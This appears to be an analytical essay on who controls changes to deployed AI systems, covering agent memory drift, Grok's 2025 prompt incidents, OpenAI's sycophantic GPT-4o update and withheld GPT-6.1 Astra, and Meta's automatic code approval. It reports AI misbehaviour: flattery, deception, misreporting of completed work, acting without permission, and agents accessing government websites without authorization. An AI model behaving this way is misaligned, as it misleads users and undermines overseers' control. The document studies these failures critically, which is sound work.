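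An engineer can also read the memory, since most of it is ordinary text. Reading it would probably expose a note recommending refunds for everyone. This would help less with the coding agent, because many notes that are each sensible can cause harm together, like the declined meetings in the example from Baum and colleagues. A better check is to keep a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse and test it on them with and without the memory.

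How often engineers should review an agent's safety depends on whether it declines steadily or suddenly. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that losing 1% of safety per generation adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. That figure is calculated from a constant rate (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395), but safety fell less evenly in the experiments that followed agents with a memory over time. The service agent changed suddenly, and the agents that Zhao and colleagues followed lost much of their safety early on. A quarterly review could easily come too late in either case.

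Shao and colleagues recommend testing each change for safety before it goes live, keeping old versions, and requiring human review before an agent alters its basic goals or safety rules. If the model is frozen, restoring the original agent is technically easy because the firm only has to delete the agent's notes. But the agent would also lose what it had learned from them. The coding agent solved 60% of its programming tasks with its notes and 46% without them.

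## Grok's prompt changes in 2025

The chatbot Grok went wrong twice in 2025 because of instructions that people had written, whereas an agent with a memory can pick up bad habits that nobody chose. Grok's developer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Grok has its own app, but both failures happened in public on Musk's social network, X, where the @grok account replies to users who mention it.

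### An edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited Grok's prompt. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had asked about something else. A baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics got one of these replies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

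Two days later, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the editor had bypassed the existing review process. xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online.

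xAI had had a warning. In February, an instruction in Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. The company therefore knew some eleven weeks before the May edit that one person could rewrite the prompt alone.

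### Retired instructions that came back

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. New lines told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok's account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments.

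Willison's best guess was that the new lines had caused the posts, but xAI blamed different text. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it traced the posts to an update of "an upstream code path", which is software that prepares what the model reads before it replies. The update restored instructions that xAI had retired. Under these, Grok was to be "maximally based" (slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects), not be afraid to "offend people who are politically correct", and mirror the tone, context and language of X users. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8.

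xAI added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers Grok". It had a commercial reason to say this, since it had released a new model, Grok 4, three days earlier and wanted developers to build on it. The statement is believable as an account of what changed that night. But on the same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without success because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Willison also passes on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who pointed out that a small change to the system prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis.

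The two accounts are compatible. The instructions may have triggered behavior that the model was already prone to because of its training. If so, removing the instructions would stop the posts, but another careless instruction could start them again.

### Why the effects were so large

When someone mentions @grok, software combines the standing instructions, the user's post and the surrounding conversation into one text, and the model replies to that text. A change to the standing instructions reaches every new conversation at once, unless the company first tries it on a small share of them, as Nubank does. A human support team given a strange new rule would probably ask about it, and some members would ignore it, whereas a model applies the rule thousands of times before anyone has a chance to ask.

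Engineers can't reliably predict what instructions will do by reading them, because the effect of each depends on the others and on what users write. Suppose the shoe shop's engineer adds two sensible sentences to the returns assistant's prompt: "Match the customer's tone" and "Don't be afraid to tell customers they are wrong." The assistant does well on 200 stored conversations with polite customers. Then a man with split boots writes in swearing, and the assistant swears back and tells him he ruined them himself. The July instructions seem to have combined in a similar way. xAI said they made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including posts with extremist views.

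The best evidence of how strongly prompts affected Grok's answers is a New York Times test described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its programming interface, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

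By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So the prompts had a large effect, but on many questions it was the opposite of what Musk had asked for. We can't learn much about July 8 from the test, because the retired instructions acted on live posts and were never in the published prompts.

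### Whose reasons Grok followed

By the counterfactual test, whoever edited Grok's prompt in May directed the change in its behavior. If that person had acted for different reasons, Grok would have given the baseball podcast only the statistics. Hardly anyone in the earlier cases affected a model so directly, yet this was clearly a failure of control.

The edit failed the tracking condition, because it is hard to see why the editor's reasons should count as the relevant ones. The editor bypassed xAI's process for deciding what went into the prompt, and the people asking Grok questions had no reason to want South African politics raised. On Veluwenkamp's view, the edit would fail even if the whole company had agreed to it, since a baseball player's record gives no reason to mention South African politics.

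xAI did not disclose the wording of the edit, so it is unclear whether Grok did what the editor wanted. The editor may have meant to change only the answers to people who asked about South Africa and accidentally changed them for everyone. According to Grok's replies to users, its prompt demanded the topic "even if the query is unrelated", which would make the result deliberate, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* cautions that chatbots often invent such explanations.

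In July, Grok followed instructions that xAI had already dropped, so its behavior reflected reasons that nobody at the company still claimed to hold. But the wish behind those instructions remained. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the posts served something like Musk's distal aim, a less progressive chatbot, but he and the company took them down once they saw them.

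Musk's control was more effective on single questions. Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matched his own view, as WUSF (2025) reported. This case passes the test for directing, and the public knows who directed it. Musk's reasons were less clearly the relevant ones, since he also promised users a politically neutral chatbot and some of them presumably relied on that promise.

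Grok 4 then began to follow Musk's opinions, though xAI said nobody there had planned this. Users saw it search X for his posts before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis".

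As far as outsiders can tell, neither incident meets the tracing condition, which requires that someone was in a position to foresee a change's effects. xAI never named the person behind the May edit, who had also avoided the colleagues best placed to question it. In July, someone at xAI worked out within four days which instructions were responsible, but only after the event. In its December risk framework, xAI (2025) commits to naming "risk owners" responsible for reducing identified risks. A risk owner could supply the accountability missing in May, but it is less clear that one would have helped in July, when nobody seems to have identified the old instructions as a risk.

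### Approval, testing and repair

No one with the authority to approve the May edit did so. xAI has not called the July update unauthorized, so it may well have passed some kind of review. But a reviewer looking at a change to upstream code might not see the sentences it would add to the prompt, and an approval process that covers only edits to the prompt file would miss such a change. The reviewer has to see the full text the model will receive, and preferably some of its replies to hostile posts.

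xAI also doesn't seem to have had a criterion that either change needed to meet. The 2025 framework contains two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK must be below one half. An antisemitic chatbot could meet both. The framework also counts system prompts among xAI's safeguards, since they tell the model to refuse certain requests and not to deceive users. A bad edit can therefore remove a protection as well as add a fault.

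The repairs are the optimists' best argument that engineers keep meaningful control. Both times, people found the cause and removed it by changing text or code, without retraining the model. The replies in May stopped within hours, and the posts in July stopped within a day. OpenAI also used a system prompt for an emergency fix in April 2025. If a fault is in the weights, the company may need weeks to correct it and may never learn exactly where it was.

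Critics can answer that the repairs started only after users had found the faults. In July, the Grok account posted that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked the millions of users on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok day and night. Grok praised Hitler in public for much of a day, so either the team was not yet working or it did not catch the posts.

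Relying on users to discover problems is also a poor safety plan for most companies. In its framework, xAI presents Grok's exposure on X as an advantage because the company can watch public interactions and respond quickly. But it also acknowledges that people mostly use AI in private, which limits what outside reports can reveal. If the shoe shop's assistant began insulting customers, each would see only their own conversation, and most would shop elsewhere rather than report it.

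Removing the July instructions did not undo all their effects. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. xAI had to add another instruction telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked".

### What became of the promises

Publishing the prompts did help outsiders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, could report on the new instructions about media bias on the morning of July 8. In January 2026, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* drew on the published safety rules, which prohibited sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women. Few competitors allowed such scrutiny. In November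 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing its prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

But the public could review only what xAI chose to upload. Willison found that the instructions blamed in July do not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, so nobody outside xAI could have objected to them in advance. In November 2025, Grok began declaring Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The published prompts had been updated three days earlier, but The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found nothing in them that clearly accounted for the flattery. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

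As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the published Grok prompts had last changed on November 18, 2025. The company had released four new versions of Grok since the start of 2026, and at least one of them probably needed a new prompt. If xAI changed the prompt even once in those ten months, it broke its promise to let the public review every change. The 2025 framework was an early sign that xAI might stop publishing its prompts, since it lists four kinds of information that the company may publish and system prompts are not among them.

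xAI did publish one new prompt in 2026, again after a scandal. In July, users discovered that its coding agent, Grok Build, could upload entire folders of their files to the company's servers. xAI switched off the uploads and released the agent's code, including its system prompt.

The other two promises are harder to check from outside because no public record shows whether the extra reviews or the round-the-clock team lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026 and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, though xAI could still have a group monitoring Grok's posts that wouldn't count as one.

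It would at least be easy for xAI to publish Grok's prompts reliably. In July 2025, Willison suggested that xAI update its prompt repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live, instead of uploading prompts by hand. To reveal a repeat of that month's incident, the repository would also have to include any instructions that upstream code adds.

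## OpenAI's release decisions in April 2025 and September 2026

The May edit to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had reviewed a ChatGPT update as planned and released it even though some expert testers had doubts about it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in internal tests.

Both decisions concerned models with newly trained weights, not new configurations of a frozen model. But a company can face the same conflict when it chooses between two prompts for a frozen model, as Nubank does with its live tests. Customers may prefer one version while the staff who know the product best distrust it, and someone has to decide whose view counts for more.

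### How the GPT-4o update passed review

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

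OpenAI then checked the candidates in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations scored them on stored test sets for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert testers talked to each new model at length. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks" and relied on the testers' taste to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, mainly to track progress.
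- Small A/B tests compared users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses, and how they used the product.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

The offline results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' doubts, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

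OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

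### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a more specific warning. Four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed said that the version released in April, known internally as HH, had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

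A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that performance metrics won out over the team's impressions.

Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't record it in the formal test results. Each side also had reason to slant its account. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake a week after making it, and ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse than ignoring a clear one. The employees spoke months later, when it was clear that the doubters had been right.

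OpenAI mainly needed better tests if the testers felt only a vague unease. But if they had named the fault, the company already had the information it needed and gave it too little weight against a favorable A/B test.

On either account, the testers did not direct the release. OpenAI launched the update despite their doubts, and would presumably also have launched it if they had had none. The release was directed by the people who made the decision. They considered withholding the update and had the authority to do so, but chose to follow the A/B result.

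### Why the users' approval misled OpenAI

OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings, then judged the result partly by how much users liked it. The A/B test could confirm that the training had made ChatGPT more likable, but not that likability was a good aim. The expert testers were the check most likely to catch the problem because they judged the model by a different standard. A company would make the same mistake if it used an optimizer to write prompts that raised customer ratings, then chose among those prompts by customer ratings.

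OpenAI also believes that several changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Someone who asks about opening a soggy cereal cafe may enjoy hearing that the idea has potential, but they have good reason to want the truth before signing a lease. In Veluwenkamp's terms, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings risks tracking what motivates people to approve of an answer while missing the reasons that count in its favor. HH may have served the users in the trial badly even if they sincerely liked it.

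How often people return to ChatGPT is no better as a guide. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but a rise in daily visits may also come partly from people who are doing badly. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

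In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would probably help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would do less about flattery they come to depend on, since they might remain satisfied for months.

A small A/B test can also miss rare harms. After August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations. If a test gave each version to 50,000 people and the new version raised this rate by a quarter, about 44 people using the new version would show such signs, compared with 35 using the old one. Chance could easily produce that difference. Yet among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would mean 87,500 more people showing these signs. OpenAI could not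 have noticed even a large effect of this kind in April, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

There is still a fair case for considering user metrics. A handful of testers cannot represent hundreds of millions of people, and always deferring to them would make the product depend on a few people's taste. The angry users who posted about HH may not have been typical either. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend.

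OpenAI could have investigated the testers' doubts before launching. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so the problem was measurable. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions a few dozen questions about obviously bad business ideas, which might have shown in an afternoon whether the new version was more sycophantic.

### What the rollback restored

The version that OpenAI brought back, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

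OpenAI couldn't restore the model's older manner while keeping its newer skills, because the better math and the excessive praise came in the same set of weights. Nubank, by contrast, can replace one step of a routine in its configuration and leave the rest alone. OpenAI's quickest remedy on Sunday night was also to change the configuration, because it could rewrite the system prompt without waiting for a different model.

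Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, and some of the cases began before its release, so it can't explain most of them. But the cases show that a chatbot's tone can matter far more than the phrase "slightly off" suggests.

### The promise to block launches

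On May 2, 2025, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to doing so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

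The promise didn't specify whose impressions could block a launch or how strong they had to be. A manager could hear that a model felt off, weigh this against a good A/B result, launch the model anyway, and argue that the promise had been kept. The company also still had a motive to favor usage. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

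### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

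The Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), gives the reasons offered by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, and was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

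The delayed model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain said that it had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The two may be closely related, because a model that looks for another route whenever it is blocked will finish more tasks but also find more ways around limits set on purpose. OpenAI might well have released the model if it had considered only the share of tasks completed.

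Zeff describes the release as scrapped, while Beaumont describes it as delayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, listed GPT-6.1 Astra among models the company had held back because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By then OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for a new one. In a fast-moving market, that delay is a real but manageable setback.

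### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI seems to have kept part of its control over its models. In April 2025, it used its deception tests mainly to track progress. In September 2026, deception was one of two faults that stopped a major release. By then, formal alignment tests could also block a model at an earlier stage. For GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block even use by its own staff.

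The more distinctive part of the promise was that testers' impressions could stop a launch even when the numbers looked good. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't evidence that they can, because the model's alignment results looked bad. The researchers who raised concerns may have noticed things that the tests missed, but Jain's explanation relied on test results and a comparison with the predecessor. The conflict was mainly between measurements of how much the model could do and measurements of how it behaved while doing it.

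A closer repeat of April 2025 would be a model that passes every test and pleases trial users but that experienced testers find slightly manipulative. OpenAI may have held back such a version without announcing it, since its November post refers to several models. Outsiders mostly hear about the models a company launches and the few large ones it publicly abandons, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

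Circumstances also favored restraint in 2026. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend. In April 2025, the people who doubted HH had little comparable outside pressure to support them. Their concern, the model's tone, was also easier to dismiss than an agent taking unauthorized actions.

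OpenAI's newer rules may matter more than the promise because they shift the burden of proof. In April 2025, the doubters had to persuade the company not to launch. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model and another before its public release, and OpenAI says that the stronger evidence required slows releases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the shelving became public, argues that the company's most advanced training runs should continue only with structured safety documentation.

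Under rules like these, a vague doubt can delay a launch because the people who want to launch must answer it. But this protects users only from the harms that the review covers. If nobody has to produce evidence that a chatbot doesn't encourage dependence, people who suspect that it does must make the case themselves, as doubters had to in April 2025.

### Who decided, and who could answer for it

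The division of work among people was similar in the two cases, but different evidence prevailed:

| Question | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the change? | Engineers, who trained many candidate versions | OpenAI's developers, who trained a more capable model |
| Who set the criterion? | OpenAI, which gave great weight to users' ratings and return visits | OpenAI, whose tests covered deception and unauthorized action |
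| Who accepted or refused it? | Unnamed decision-makers accepted it despite testers' doubts | OpenAI refused it; Jain explained the decision publicly |
| What did refusal or reversal cost? | About a day's work, public embarrassment, and a return to another flattering version | A missed October launch |
| Who understood it well enough to answer for it? | Possibly the testers, but they did not make the decision | Jain could name both faults and answered for the decision |

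The April release probably failed the tracing condition. The Model Behavior team apparently understood what HH would do to conversations, but the people with authority to release it may have heard the team's doubts without grasping how serious they were. Turley oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI's account nor the Times report establishes who made the final decision.

In September, the head of safety systems could explain what was wrong with the model and defended the decision in public, which comes much closer to meeting that condition. It is less clear how much discretion anyone used. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but not whether the bar was a fixed score or a judgment about the results as a whole. If it was a fixed score, the people who set it directed the decision, and they may have set it months before anyone had seen what GPT-6.1 Astra would do.

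## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Engineers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set risk limits that determine in advance what will happen to thousands of code changes a day. Software called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves changes that stay within those limits, often before anyone has read them. Adams, Banga and colleagues, who all work at Meta, describe the system and its results in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, published in May 2026.

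RADAR reviews code rather than prompts, but some of that code comes from a coding agent called RACER, which engineers configure by writing *runbooks*. A runbook is a prompt for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code or moving files to a new framework. RACER follows the runbook, writes the code in a sandbox, runs checks and submits the result. The configuration also includes permissions, and the important one here is how many of a runbook's changes may take effect without a human reading them. RADAR bases this largely on the runbook's track record.

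### More code than people can read

In one year, the amount of code in a typical change by a Meta developer rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

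Other companies have the same problem. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of changes awaiting review as the new constraint on software teams. Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in November 2026. A firm can respond to the backlog by hiring reviewers, writing less code or reading less of it. Meta chose to read less, starting with the changes least likely to do damage.

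### How a change gets through

A change that RACER writes from a runbook goes through these stages:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR checks the runbook's record and rejects changes to certain code, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting.
2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, meaning a failure in a live product. It ranks the change against others. A threshold of P20 admits only the safest 20%.
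3. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It can approve only if it finds no risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. **Automatic checks.** RADAR runs fixed tests that don't depend on a model's opinion.

An approved change lands, or joins the shared codebase, after a delay during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

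When a script makes the same fully specified edit everywhere, someone approves the script once, and its changes skip both the risk score and the language model. Engineers' own changes face a stricter default threshold, P5. If such a change passes, its author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it later. A second, stricter set of checks can waive that later review too. The author can always choose to have a person review the change before landing it.

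The most trusted runbooks have a threshold of P50. RACER can therefore land changes that no one has read, even when the same score would make them too risky for an engineer to land before review. Meta has some reason to allow this, since each runbook does one narrow job and has a track record, while an engineer's next change could be of any kind.

### The rules for a runbook

To qualify for automatic approval, a runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents over the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook must also have landed some minimum number of changes. A daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000, then limits how many more can land automatically. The default risk threshold is P20. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with certain words in its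 name, such as "test", so that RACER can't alter the testing system unsupervised.

These rules are sensible and respond to evidence. If two runbooks made identical edits but people had often reverted one's changes, RADAR would block that one and let the other continue. But the rules also have gaps. When a runbook has landed 300 changes without an incident, its true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 100. At the cap of 2,000 changes a day, that would mean 20 incidents a day. The first incident would end the runbook's eligibility, but many other changes might have landed by then.

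Sixty days is also too short to reveal some faults. Suppose the shoe shop has a runbook for deleting code that no customer has used for two months. The runbook works well from February until April, when RACER deletes code that runs only in December and January to give customers extra time to return Christmas presents. The language model might well approve the deletion, because removing dead code is on its list of safe changes. Nothing breaks until December, so the runbook keeps a clean record for eight months after the mistake.

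The rejection rate also becomes less informative as more of a runbook's changes land unread, because people reject only changes they have read. Adams and colleagues don't mention restarting the 60 days when someone edits a runbook or replaces the model that follows it. Pan and colleagues found that prompts become fitted to one model's behavior, so a clean record with the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

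### What the low incident rate can show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, reviewing about 25,000 on its busiest day. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

That doesn't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it selects the safest changes before it approves anything. The risk score alone can create a large difference in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 changes would cause incidents. The 10,000 flagged changes would contain 60 of these, or 6 per 1,000. The other 90,000 would contain 40, or about 0.44 per 1,000. The second group's rate is less than a thirteenth of the first's, although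 both had the same review. RADAR's other rules then remove more of the risk.

Domain experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more relevant evidence, but it depends on judging in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed. A better test would take the changes RADAR is about to approve, send a random share to human reviewers, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, and point out that engineers can fix a fault without reporting an incident.

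Human review may be a lower standard than it sounds, though. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 changes in 261 code repositories and reports that 62% of approvals contained no text and only one change in 23 got a request for revisions. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a tool for making reviewers understand what they approve. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything. Still, a model that reads every line might catch faults that a tired reviewer would miss.

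RADAR saves time. With RADAR, the median time a change spends in review is 35% lower than for changes that people review. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", but a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took three or four times as long.

### Doubling the threshold

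Meta raised the risk threshold from P25 to P50, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased the number of approvals without making the codebase less safe.

The move very likely increased approvals, but the paper gives no earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. The evidence on safety is weaker, because the revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 changes together and don't show how the newly admitted ones did. For example, if five-sixths of the changes came before the move and people reverted 1% of them, and the rate then doubled to 2%, the combined rate would be about 1.17%. If people reverted 3.5% of all other changes, RADAR's rate would still be a third of that, so the headline figure would hide the doubling.

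Organizations within Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has made its limit for bots so loose that the risk score effectively no longer filters their changes, leaving more of the screening to the language model.

### GreenLight and the survey of reviewers

RADAR excludes open-source code, but PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library that Meta created, now has a version of RADAR. In November, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that PyTorch's GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the project's maintainers.

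In its May plan for automatic approval, PyTorch (2026) called the project "human review bottlenecked" but said it did not intend to relax its standard for accepting code. Only maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question would get automatic approval. PyTorch also expects people to read every line that an AI writes for them in the main codebase. If maintainers do so, GreenLight removes only the second human reader, whereas a change from a RACER runbook may have no human reader.

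Automatic approval is spreading in other forms. Since September, GitHub has let administrators allow its assistant to approve changes, though the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The web company Vercel uses a model to label each change as high or low risk, and always has a person review changes to payments or security. Vercel reports the result in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

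*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) describes a wider survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Of these respondents, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if managers believe that their reviewers can't keep up.

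In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work where agents check their own code and people check it too. But 58% said that they understand the intent of AI-generated code without understanding every detail, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. A risk score could help reviewers identify those changes, even at a firm where people approve everything.

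### Directing through thresholds

One can see RADAR as a better use of engineers' judgment, because they no longer spend it on formatting changes. Instead, they decide which code is off limits, how much risk to accept, which runbooks to bar, and when to pause automation after an incident. Each decision affects thousands of changes. More cautious engineers at one organization could set the risk limit at P20 where others set it at P50, and fewer changes would land unread. By the counterfactual test, whoever sets those limits directs the adaptation.

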